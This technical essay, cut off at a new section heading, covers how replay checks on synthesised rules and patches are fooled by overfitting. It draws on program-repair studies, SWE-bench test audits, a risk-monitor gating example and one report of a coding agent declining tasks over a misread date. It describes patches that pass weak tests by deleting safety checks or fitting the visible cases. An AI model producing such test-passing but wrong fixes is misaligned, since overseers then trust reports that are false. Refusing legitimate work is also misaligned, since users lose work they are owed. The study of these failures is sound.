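# Validating a Program-Synthesised Heuristic by Replaying Past Failures: How the Test Is Fooled by Overfitting and What Guards Against It

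## How replay checks work and how a useless rule can pass

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do. The description can be a logical formula, but it is often a handful of examples, which can come from a system's record of its own mistakes. A program, nowadays usually a language model, reads a list of past failures and writes a short function to prevent them. This function, called a synthesised rule, may be a patch to faulty code, a heuristic that picks the next step of a plan, or a guard that blocks an agent's action before it happens.

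A replay check tests a rule before it goes into use by running it on the old cases to see whether the failures go away. It is the easiest test to run, because it needs no new data, exposes no user to an untried rule and often finishes in seconds. Its weakness is that it tests the rule on the same cases that were used to produce it. A rule can pass by matching only those cases and then do nothing to prevent the next failure. Such a rule overfits, meaning that it passes the cases used to build or select it but fails on new cases of the same kind. Overfitting is well known in machine learning, and *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) made an early systematic measurement of it in automated program repair by testing patches on cases that the repair tools had not used. Replay checks are still in use. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses one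 in a system that writes guards for language-model agents.

### The loop

In an invented example, an agent has booked 100 parcel deliveries for a shop. The parcel arrived in 88 cases, which form the success set. In the other 12, the failure set, the agent sent the parcel to a depot that was closed that day. The record of each case holds its number, the address, the date, the depot and what the agent did.

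The loop begins with recording a failure, which requires the inputs and a reliable way to tell that the case went wrong. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating agents that operate computers, turns a failed run into a reusable test only if replaying the run reproduces the failure and a reference run passes the same grader. Without the second condition, the platform would accept a grader that fails every run, and no rule could satisfy it.

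Next the synthesiser reads the failures, sometimes alongside successes, and writes a candidate rule. The replay then runs the candidate on the old cases, and its value depends heavily on what it checks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a study of an agent system in production, describes a repair to the mix of months in a generated document. The repair shipped with 22 passing tests, but they all checked the mechanism rather than which months the user would see, and the repair had only moved the defect.

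If the candidate passes, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system returns the errors (failures the candidate missed and successes it blocked) to the synthesiser, which tries again. The design comes from an older method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) describes this method as an exchange between a learner and an oracle. The learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far. The oracle either proves that the program meets its specification on every input or finds an input on which it fails, which is added to the examples for the next round.

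A replay check keeps the exchange but can't prove the program correct on every input, because it has 100 cases instead of a specification covering all inputs. Castle and Rubeck (2026) state a theorem in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* that guarantees only that a passing program is correct on the selected cases, as the checking code defines "correct".

### Three kinds of replay

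People use the word "replay" for three procedures, which differ in how much of the past can change.

One method is to re-run a test suite. Each test runs the new code from start to finish on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. For the delivery agent, a test would supply a date and a depot and expect a refusal. This is harder with agents because a language model may answer differently each time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) deals with this by taking the model's first reply from the recording and running the tool under repair, and everything after it, for real. When every step came from the recording, the tests gave the same results for repaired and faulty code, since the changed code never ran.

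To measure how little one recording covers, they also made 192 small, deliberate changes to the repaired tools. Their tests caught 51. No test built from those recordings could have caught another 110, because the change was in code that did not run on the recorded input or it left the decision on that input unchanged.

Another procedure runs only the rule, which checks each action in a frozen log and either allows or blocks it. This is fast, and the results are exact up to the first action the rule blocks. After that point, the log shows what happened when the action went ahead, rather than what would have happened if the rule had blocked it.

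Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, illustrate a limit of replay checks with a four-step episode in which a monitor gives the agent's actions risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The log shows that a new gate that stops anything above 0.94 would act on the third step. Whether the stop would have prevented harm depends on when the harm occurred, which can't be determined from a log that records only that it did. If the gate refuses the action and lets the agent try again, the log also can't show how the agent would respond, because the original run contained no such refusal.

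The gap is large in practice. Zhao and colleagues evaluated two such retry gates using 7,200 logged episodes from a command-line sandbox. A gate could be approved only if harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes. From the log alone, they could only place the harm rate between 24.4% and 34.5% for one gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the other. Both ranges include 25%, so the log was not enough to decide on either gate. They then restored a saved state for each episode that a gate would have blocked and let the agent continue from there, which gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%. Live trials gave 28.8% and 16.5%, which meant rejecting the first gate and approving the second.

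In that last step they used re-simulation, the remaining kind of replay, which means restoring the situation, applying the rule, and letting later events unfold afresh. Counterfactual replay is re-simulation in which the experimenter changes a single decision to learn what that decision caused. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about why an agent failed should rest on such a re-run, and that the experimenter should first measure whether the restored state behaves like the original.

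Their own measurement shows why. They saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then restored them unchanged. The snapshots matched the original states exactly by digital fingerprint. Yet the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had left out the current position in the random number stream. Saving that position as well removed every difference. Five copies restored from one snapshot always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The experiment used no language model and the final grade never changed, so the effect on a real agent's results remains unmeasured.

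Replays can also leak smaller details, such as the current date. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) restored old copies of a file repository and asked a coding agent to repeat past tasks in them. The agent read the date from the host computer's clock, thought the old deadlines were imminent, and declined the work in 7 of 30 runs.

### Three rules with the same score

Suppose the synthesiser produces three guards for the invented delivery agent. Rule A refuses a booking if its case number is on a list of 12 numbers. Rule B refuses every booking. Rule C refuses a booking if the depot is closed on the delivery date, which is the real cause of the failures. The three rules give identical results when replayed on the failure set, but their results differ in the other columns.

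| Rule (invented example) | Recorded failures prevented, of 12 | Recorded successes blocked, of 88 | New failures prevented, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists the 12 case numbers | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B: blocks everything | 12 | 88 | 10 |
| C: names the real cause | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Replaying the successes exposes rule B but not rule A, which gets all 100 old cases right. It also makes rule C look worse than rule A, because rule C blocks three deliveries that went well (a neighbouring depot had taken the parcels in). Each of those is a false block, a refusal of an action that was correct. A system that ranks candidates by their results on the old cases will therefore put the list of case numbers in rule A above rule C, which identifies the cause. A system that tolerates no false blocks will reject rule C.

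Only new failures expose rule A, which misses all of them. If rule C catches nine in ten, the chance that it misses three in a row is one in a thousand, so three new failures are enough to distinguish the two rules. Rule B catches all of them, so the test must also include successes to expose it.

Synthesisers rarely write rules that list case numbers, and hiding the numbers from them doesn't prevent overfitting. A rule can pick out one recorded case just as reliably by its other details, for example by refusing a 2.3-kilogram parcel to a particular street on a particular Tuesday.

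The synthesiser can also overfit to the success set. Once the loop reports rule C's three false blocks, the synthesiser may add an exception for exactly those three deliveries. The rule then has no false blocks on the record, but it treats next month's deliveries just as it did before. Any case whose result goes back to the synthesiser becomes part of the data used to build the rule, so a reliable estimate of false blocks needs new successes as well as new failures.

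### Memorisation and luck

Rule A passes because it stores the answers. A useless rule can also pass by coincidence, and the two faults need different remedies. *Automatic Programming*, a 2024 survey of code generation, illustrates both with the task of writing a program that turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9. The general rule is to square the input. A program that adds the input to itself passes the first example by coincidence but fails the second, where it gives 6. A program with the line "if the input is 2, output 4" stores the first answer, and with one more such line, it passes the second example too.

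Luck has a simple formula. Suppose a useless rule fixes any given failure with probability q, independently of the others. It fixes all k failures with probability q^k, and so falls short with probability 1 − q^k. If the synthesiser tries N such candidates, also independent of each other, all of them fall short with probability (1 − q^k)^N. The chance that at least one useless candidate fixes everything is therefore

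1 − (1 − q^k)^N.

With q = 0.2 and k = 3, a single candidate passes 0.8% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 candidates passes is about 55%. The check is just as strict for each candidate, but a larger search gives more opportunities for one to pass by luck. The same arithmetic applies to rare bugs in software testing. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a bug that appears in 10% of runs and so has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five. *CVeDRL* (2026), which concerns choosing among programs written by a language model, similarly reasons that the chance of a wrong program passing a suite shrinks exponentially as the number of test pairs grows, while the chances of error add up over all the wrong candidates.

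Replaying more failures makes a lucky pass much less likely. With all 12 failures of the delivery agent and the same q, the chance that one of 100 useless candidates passes is about four in ten million. That holds only if the failures are independent, and recorded failures often are not. If the 12 cases are three incidents recorded four times each, k is 3 and the chance is 55% again. The success set also helps, because a guard that refuses one booking in five at random would block about 18 of the 88 good deliveries.

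None of this rules out a lookup table, which fixes each recorded failure with certainty. In the formula q is 1, so the table passes however many failures are replayed, as long as it has an entry for each one. *SynGuar* (2021) reports that a synthesiser learning from examples to split text into words was still overfitting after nine of them. Earlier work had used anywhere from 2 to 50 examples, with little reason for the choice.

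Limiting what the synthesiser may write restrains lookup tables. A table grows with every failure while rule C stays the same length, so a cap on code size favours the general rule. A narrower programming language has a similar effect. Padhi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of examples, if the language is rich enough, every learner has some problem it cannot solve with that many examples. They also had one tool search for the same loop condition in six languages of increasing richness. It needed 19 rounds of counterexamples in the second-narrowest language and 88 in the richest, where many more wrong programs happened to fit the examples so far. The tool found no answer in the narrowest language, and a language too limited to express lookup tables may also be too limited to express rule C.

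### Four questions for a rule

A passing replay doesn't show whether the rule works on new cases, causes harm elsewhere, or was needed, or whether the recorded events would have stayed the same with the rule in place.

A held-out test checks the rule directly on new cases, which played no part in writing or selecting it. An adversarial test searches for inputs on which the rule does badly, as the oracle does in Padhi and colleagues' work, rather than sampling ordinary inputs. For rule C, a month of ordinary bookings might include no public holiday, whereas a search over dates would soon reach one.

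Even formal verification can pass a wrong design when coverage is thin in this way. In *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026), a language model produced software designs that provably satisfied every scenario it was given but were not the designs the researchers intended. Missing scenarios were the main cause, and overfitting to the given ones came second.

Held-out cases are also limited because they usually come from the same period as the rest of the record. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models speed up programs that check permissions, and accepted only versions that passed the full initial tests. They then introduced a new way for permission to lapse, which none of their test sets, including the hidden ones, had contained. Of the 24 programs that one of the models had optimised, 22 now acted without permission.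 The original, slower programs stayed correct.

Rule B's fault is that it harms other cases, as does any change that causes a regression, a case that used to succeed and now fails. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by counting unauthorised actions and completed legitimate work separately, so a program that refuses everything cannot pass for a repaired one. Over-blocking may well be more common than overfitting. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that detect a type of security flaw, starting from one vulnerable piece of code and its fix. Among 4,360 failed attempts, about 16% failed because they raised too many false alarms and under 4% because they overfitted to the one fix. Those shares cover only attempts that the benchmark caught, so they are weak evidence of how many lookup tables would pass a less strict check.

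A replay check can overlook whether a rule is needed, because a past failure may not recur even without the rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi re-ran five past failures of coding agents, three times with the fix and three times without. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure did not occur in either condition. A replay check that looked only at the runs with the fix would have wrongly credited it with three successes. The numbers are small, and the original failures involved other models, so the agent may no longer make the mistake, or the re-run may not have reproduced what triggered it. The fix deserved credit only in the fourth task, where the failure occurred in all three runs without it and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

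That comparison is a causal test, meaning that the only difference at the start is whether the rule is in use. The last question needs a causal test too. Replaying a frozen log means assuming that the recorded events would have happened in the same order whatever the rule did, which is doubtful for the delivery agent. When rule C refuses a booking, the agent will try another day. The depot for that day may also be closed, or the new booking may take the last place on a van that, in the log, carried one of the 88 parcels that arrived.

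## Program repair: patches that pass the tests that exposed the bug

In automated program repair, the synthesised rule is a patch, a small change to faulty code, and the replay check is a run of the program's test suite. A common scheme, generate-and-validate, starts from a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The failing tests reproduce the bug and serve as the failure set. The passing tests record behaviour the patch should preserve and serve as the success set. The repair tool generates candidate patches, runs the tests on each, and accepts a patch that passes them all.

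Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests that exposed the bug. It is correct only if it removes the bug for every input and leaves the rest of the program working. Since 2015 several groups have measured how many plausible patches are correct.

### GenProg, Kali and the deletion of code

GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, was a well-known early example of the scheme. It looks for statements that run during the failing test and randomly deletes code there or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program. It reuses existing code because programmers who get some logic wrong in one place have often got it right in another. GenProg scores each patched program by the tests it passes. Programs with higher scores are more likely to go through to the next round, where GenProg recombines and mutates them. It repeats this process until a program passes every test or time runs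 out. In 2012 its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real programs such as PHP and gzip.

For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the published patches and reran the tests. Only 110 of the 414 patches passed. The rest had been accepted because the original check relied on something weaker than the program's output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited without signalling an error. For PHP, GenProg ran the test script, itself a PHP program, on the patched version of PHP. A patch that crashed the interpreter also crashed the script that was supposed to report the failure, and the test runner counted the crash as a pass.

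They then examined the 110 patches that passed. Five were correct, covering 2 of the 105 defects, and each of the others has a fault that an additional test exposes. Although the patches looked complicated, 104 of the 110 amounted to a single deletion that removed a statement or block, or stopped a function or the whole program early.

Deleting code can make every test pass when the failing test is the only test of some feature. Suppose a program refuses images above a certain size, and a mistake in the check makes it refuse one valid image too. The failing test uses the valid image, and no test uses an oversized one. If the tool deletes the check, the failing test passes and so do all the others. Something similar happened in libtiff, where the patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow and so reopened a security hole that had let remote attackers run their own code. Other patches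 left programs unable to do ordinary tasks such as decompressing files.

In program repair, a patch that deletes a feature is like rule B, the guard that refuses every booking. Unlike rule B, the deletion can't be caught by the success set if no test uses the deleted feature.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, to find out how much of GenProg's record could be explained by deletion. Kali can delete a statement or block, force a branch condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early return into a function. It tries these edits on the 500 statements that appear most closely related to the failure and accepts a patch under the usual rule, with the broken test scripts repaired. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE (which searches in a fixed order).

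| Tool | Defects attempted | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali cannot write new logic, yet it did at least as well as the others, so on these defects a passing test suite was no evidence that the more elaborate searches had contributed anything. A deletion-only tool is a simple control for any replay check, because it shows how many failures disappear when a system only deletes code. Kali's patches are still of some use, since they often point to the lines that a developer needs to change. By Qi and colleagues' count, 36 of the benchmark's 105 defects were deliberate changes of functionality rather than bugs.

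When Qi and colleagues strengthened the tests, the replay check stopped accepting GenProg's bad patches, but GenProg still found no correct ones. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and re-ran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced them. It found 13 new patches, for two defects, and all were wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. They suggest that GenProg's edits cannot produce most of the correct patches, and that the search has little to guide it. When only one test fails, every candidate that doesn't pass all the tests scores about the same as the unpatched program.

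### One test suite to guide the repair and another to judge it

Qi and colleagues had to judge every patch by analysis. Smith and colleagues avoided this by choosing programs that had two independent, fairly thorough test suites, using one to guide the repair and the other to grade it.

The data came from an introductory C course. Students had submitted solutions to six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers or counting syllables, and the researchers collected 998 faulty versions. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment text alone, dividing the possible inputs into groups that a program should handle alike and taking one from each. The researchers produced a second suite mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyses code to generate test inputs, until the tests covered every branch of the instructor's solution.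 Each suite had six to ten tests per program.

In the main experiment, the tools used the instructor's tests to guide the repair. Of the 998 versions, 778 passed at least one of these tests and failed at least one. For each of these versions, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) received a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tests, with the same ratio of passing to failing tests. Each tool made 20 attempts with different random seeds at every combination of version and test sample, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a plausible patch for 59.9% of the faulty programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%.

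Every plausible patch had, by definition, passed all the tests its tool was given. On the held-out suite, the median patch passed 75% of tests for both tools, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. How bad these results are depends on how well the program worked before the patch. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. With TrpAutoRepair, the patched program was often worse than the original. This matters for replay checks in general because a system in production usually works most of the time, so a rule written to remove its few remaining failures can damage a lot of correct behaviour.

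When a tool received more of the instructor's tests, its patches passed more held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear for both tools, but the number of tests explained only a small part of the variation between patches. Smith and colleagues describe the trend as an effect of coverage, but they varied the share of the suite each tool received, so a tool with more coverage also had more outputs to match.

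The origin of the tests made a larger difference. The patches did much worse when KLEE's tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests checked it than when the roles were reversed. This may be because KLEE generates inputs that reach each branch of one particular solution, whereas the instructor chose inputs that represented the requirements, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Of two other proposed remedies, trimming patches to their shortest form left overfitting unchanged, and combining several patches for the same bug reduced it only slightly. The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final fixes did not do significantly better on the held-out suite than the tools' patches.

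### Sorting the patches afterwards

Homework programs are a weak basis for claims about commercial software, and later studies moved to Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. They also examined whether a second program could detect the bad patches that a repair tool produces. Some of these detectors look for suspicious features in the patch's code, some run the patched program on extra inputs, and others use a model trained on past patches that people have labelled as correct or overfitting.

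Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, argue that earlier evaluations flattered these detectors. Researchers had pooled patches from tools with different time limits, or added human-written fixes to balance the data, and so tested the detectors on a mixture that no developer would meet. Williams and colleagues generated patches under uniform conditions and compared six detectors with a developer who simply reads the patches in random order. If a bug has N patches, K of them correct, the chance that this developer finds a correct one among the first n is

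1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. With six patches, two of them correct, reading two at random succeeds 60% of the time.

Random selection beat the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector, partly because there are few patches to sort. In an earlier experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, ten repair tools ran on Defects4J for three hours and produced patches for 155 bugs. The median number of distinct patches per tool and bug was two, few enough for a developer to read without help.

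The result applies less directly to a system that accepts its own rules without anyone reading them, because what matters there is how many bad patches get past the detector, however short the list. The trained models were fast and good at discarding bad patches. The detectors that ran the program were better at recognising correct patches, but they were slow and let more bad ones through.

### Language models and tests they write themselves

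Language models have since replaced random edits, and in many current systems they also produce the failure set used for replay. Users usually describe a bug in prose and supply no test, so the model writes a test from the report, and the system uses that test to choose or improve the patch.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how this affects reliability. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. Each task gives a repair system the issue text and the old code, but withholds the tests the developers wrote for their own fix. The study used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. For each task, an existing system called Agentless wrote a patch and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test, both using the same language model.

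With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the 449 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the developers' hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed the generated test (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. Some of these patches may be too narrow, and others may have failed because the generated test checked for the wrong behaviour. The failure rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Both models are older, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, though the design of the loop is still in use.

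The researchers then tried to fix the patches that had failed the generated test. In a loop that ran up to 15 times, the model saw the test, its results, and the relevant code, and could revise either the patch or the test. In an example from Django, a web framework, the first patch for displaying JSON data failed the generated test. The revised patch passed it but failed other cases in the hidden tests.

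For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loop started from 220 failing patches and got 22 of them to pass the visible test. Of those 22, 14 failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall overfitting rate to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose to 35.9%. Patches that passed the visible test only after going through the loop were thus much more likely to fail the hidden tests than those that had passed at the first attempt.

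The loop still helped a little. Eight of the 22 revised patches passed the hidden tests, but one of those eight tasks had already been solved before the revision, and the loop broke the earlier solutions to two other tasks. The net gain was five tasks out of 449, whereas a replay check on the visible test alone would have shown a gain of 22.

Hiding the test from the model seems a natural defence, since a model can't tailor a patch to a test it hasn't seen. Ahmed and colleagues told the model only whether its patch had passed, first with extra guidance about where the fault lay, then without it.

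| What the model saw (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Revised patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generated test and extra guidance | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| Pass or fail, and extra guidance | 18 | 13 (72.2%) |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57.1%) |

Fewer patches passed, but more than half of those that did were still wrong. With GPT-4o, the share of bad patches was higher in both restricted conditions than when the model could see the test. The samples are small, so the ordering of the rows means little. The persistent overfitting is less surprising given that Smith and colleagues' students, who also worked from results alone, overfitted too. With fifteen attempts, a patch could also pass by luck.

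To estimate the most that better tests could help, the researchers also ran the loop with the developers' hidden tests revealed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then solved 243 tasks, up from 229. Of the patches that passed the revealed tests, 5.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke older tests that should have continued to pass. So the success set is still needed even when people who knew the right answer wrote the failure set.

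### Audits of the hidden tests

Ahmed and colleagues use the developers' tests to decide whether a patch is correct, but those tests are also only a sample. Developers write them to confirm one particular fix, not to separate every correct patch from every wrong one. Several groups have now checked how many wrong patches pass such tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. The task was to make Django pass the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line client in an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the official fix first converts the password to text. The official test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches written by AI agents passed without the conversion. They failed when a new test supplied a password that was not text.

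SWE-ABS finds such gaps in two stages. First, a language model writes extra tests from the issue, the official fix and the existing tests. It loosens any that depend on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and adds more for lines connected to the fix that no test has run. In the second stage, the model writes deliberately faulty patches that still pass the tests. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the official fix. A faulty patch that passes leads to a new test, and an equivalent patch that fails leads to a looser test. This is close to counterexample-guided synthesis, except that the loop improves the tests rather than the program.

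Yu and colleagues applied the stronger tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the official tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. An earlier project, UTBoost, had also added tests written by a language model, but it did not search for faulty patches. Its tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041.

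With the initial set of extra tests, at least one patch failed on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests to cover unvisited lines raised this only to 198. A test can run a line without checking whether it did the right thing. Using the deliberately faulty patches raised the count to 251. The researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained faulty logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

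*SWE-ABS* used agents from 2025. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Working without assistance, the model passed the official tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A second language model then searched for tests that each passing patch would fail and the official fix would pass. After this search, the model's patches still passed on only 58.2% of the tasks. The paper describes the loss as about a quarter of the passing patches, but it was 134 of 425, or just under a third. The 26.8-point drop is a share of all 500 tasks.

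*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) applies a similar method, differential testing, to patches from three earlier systems. Its tool, PatchDiff, automatically searches for inputs on which an agent's patch and the human-written one behave differently, so a person can concentrate on those cases.

The main results are easier to compare side by side.

| Patches | Tests they had already passed | Further check | Failed the further check |
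|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg (Qi and colleagues) | Original test suite | Analysis and new tests | 105 of 110 (95%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Ahmed and colleagues) | One generated test | Developers' hidden tests | 50 of 229 (22%) |
| GPT-4o (Ahmed and colleagues) | One generated test | Developers' hidden tests | 58 of 176 (33%) |
| 30 leading agents (Yu and colleagues) | Developers' hidden tests | Strengthened tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (20%) |
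| Claude Opus 4.8 (Ma and colleagues) | Developers' hidden tests | Search for differences from the official fix | 134 of 425 (32%) |

No two of these studies used the same check on the same kind of patch, so the last column can't be read as a trend. The tests that exposed bad patches in Ahmed and colleagues' rows (third column) are the same tests that bad patches passed in the rows below (second column), so the 22% and 33% are probably underestimates.

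The word "overfitting" also fits the lower rows less well. The agents on SWE-bench never saw the hidden tests, so they can't have tailored their patches to them unless a model had been trained on the official fix or its tests. The wrong patches passed mostly because the tests were too weak to tell them from correct ones. Withholding tests from the synthesiser prevents tailoring but doesn't make weak tests stronger.

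Tests for harder tasks can be just as weak. SWE-Bench Pro is a later benchmark that requires larger code changes. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, scores dropped by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then reviewed that benchmark for flawed tasks too.

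### When the check is too strict

All these audits depend on someone's judgement of what behaviour is correct, and most take it from the official fix. But a patch can differ from the official fix and still be correct. In the Django example, the requirement about passwords that are not text comes from the fix. The issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, asks for a change in how the client starts and doesn't mention such passwords.

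Yu and colleagues checked for this problem by reading the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, they found tests that required details specific to the official fix, and they loosened or removed those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so most of the effect does not depend on them. Their paper calls 53 in 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of good patches that the tests reject, which nobody measured.

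The original tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an OpenAI audit in which experienced engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with at least six reviews per task. They found tests that depended on a particular implementation and tests that checked for requirements missing from the issue. OpenAI had picked tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so faults are likely more common among these 138 than among the other 362.

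The same objection applies to Ma and colleagues' audit. It counts a patch as wrong if the patch gives a different result from the official fix on any test, and language models wrote the tests. Some of the 134 rejected patches may be legitimate alternatives, so the true share of bad patches could be below a third. It is hard to say how far below without checking the rejected patches by hand.

Patches can also be judged without relying on the official fix, by asking the software's maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR showed maintainers AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. Maintainers consider more than a patch's behaviour, so a patch they refuse to merge may still behave correctly. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that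 failed the tests, so its results cannot show whether the tests rejected any good patches.

### Remedies that do not need the right answer in advance

*SWE-ABS* needs an official fix, a requirement that Yu and colleagues list among its limitations. A benchmark auditor has such a fix, but a system that has just recorded a new failure does not. Finding a check that works without one is the harder problem.

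Generating more tests is the easiest option. Programs such as KLEE can produce many inputs, but a test also needs the correct output, and the program itself is not a reliable source of that for a bug nobody has fixed yet. Smith and colleagues took the expected outputs for KLEE's inputs from the instructor's solution, and patches guided by those tests still generalised worse than patches guided by the instructor's own tests. Ahmed and colleagues report results for expected outputs that a language model writes from a bug report.

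Another approach uses the unpatched program as a partial guide. A patch should change the faulty behaviour and little else, so it is suspect if it changes what the program does on unrelated inputs. Opad, a tool from 2017, applies this idea cautiously. It generates random inputs and rejects a patch that makes the program crash or misuse memory where the original did not. Nobody has to supply correct outputs, because a new crash is bad whatever the program was meant to do.

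Such a comparison could catch one of the deletions that Qi and colleagues found, in which a patch removed an over-cautious check and allowed a buffer overflow, but only if a random input reached that code. It would miss a patch that quietly returns the wrong answer, and one that repairs only the reported case, because on every other input the patched program behaves as the faulty one did. For the delivery agent, the comparison could catch a rule that breaks cases in the success set, but it would miss rule A, the list of old case numbers.

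Checking a patch against a formal specification is the strongest check, because a verifier can try to prove the patch correct for every permitted input. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that some overfitting is unavoidable without a full specification, however good the tests are, because a test suite describes correct behaviour only in part.

Ma and colleagues built specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, which cut off part of certain histograms because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plotted box and some point to touch each of the four sides. The second condition rules out an enormous box, which would satisfy the first, more obvious condition but make the plot useless.

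Since a specification can be as lax as a test suite, the researchers tested theirs. It had to accept the official fix and reject the old, faulty code. It also had to reject all but a few versions of the fix that had been deliberately altered in small ways. Language models then searched for wrong programs that the specification would accept and correct behaviour that it would forbid. Verifying whole repositories was impractical, so the proofs cover only the changed code and rely on stated assumptions about the functions it calls. The researchers checked those assumptions by running the real functions on large numbers of inputs. The verifiers also work on a translation of the code, and the evidence that it matches the Python patch comes from testing and the judgement of language models.

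When given the correct specification, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95.1% of the tasks as judged by the official tests, averaged over three verification systems, compared with 85.0% without it. Telling the model only which functions to change raised the score to 88.2%, which accounts for part of the gain. When a pass also required a proof, and agreement between the proved code and the submitted patch, the average fell by 0.9 points.

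That small loss is not directly comparable with the drop from 85.0% to 58.2%, because the proof and the search for differences are separate checks. A closer comparison is a run in which the model received the specification in structured English. Its score fell from 97.8% on the official tests to 80.0% after the same kind of search. Ma and colleagues stress this 17.8-point drop as evidence that only a formal specification is enough. But 80.0% is also far above 58.2%, so a good description in plain language appears to have prevented many of the bad patches, even though it could not certify that the remaining patches were correct.

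In all of these runs the specification was correct because the researchers had consulted the official fix when they built it. When the model had to write its own specification from the issue, the gain disappeared. Scores on the official tests ranged from 83.8% to 85.6%, about the same as with no specification. Only 56% of the model's specifications passed a separate audit. The usual fault, present in 42.5% of them, was that they covered too few functions and left the rest of the required behaviour unspecified. They seldom misdescribed the functions they did cover. Among the specifications the model wrote while repairing, the audit rejected 92% of those whose patches had failed the official tests and 51% of those whose patches had passed.

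## MetaAct: action rules checked against logged successes and failures

A guard can only refuse actions, whereas a patch can change anything a program does. This makes guards easy to replay, because a log of past episodes is enough to work out which recorded actions a guard would have refused. MetaAct, built by Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *AGENT-RISK*), relies on this property. A language model reads an agent's logged failures and successes, then proposes guards. The system accepts a guard if it blocks at least one action in the failures and few useful actions elsewhere.

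### An ordering rule for thermometer tasks

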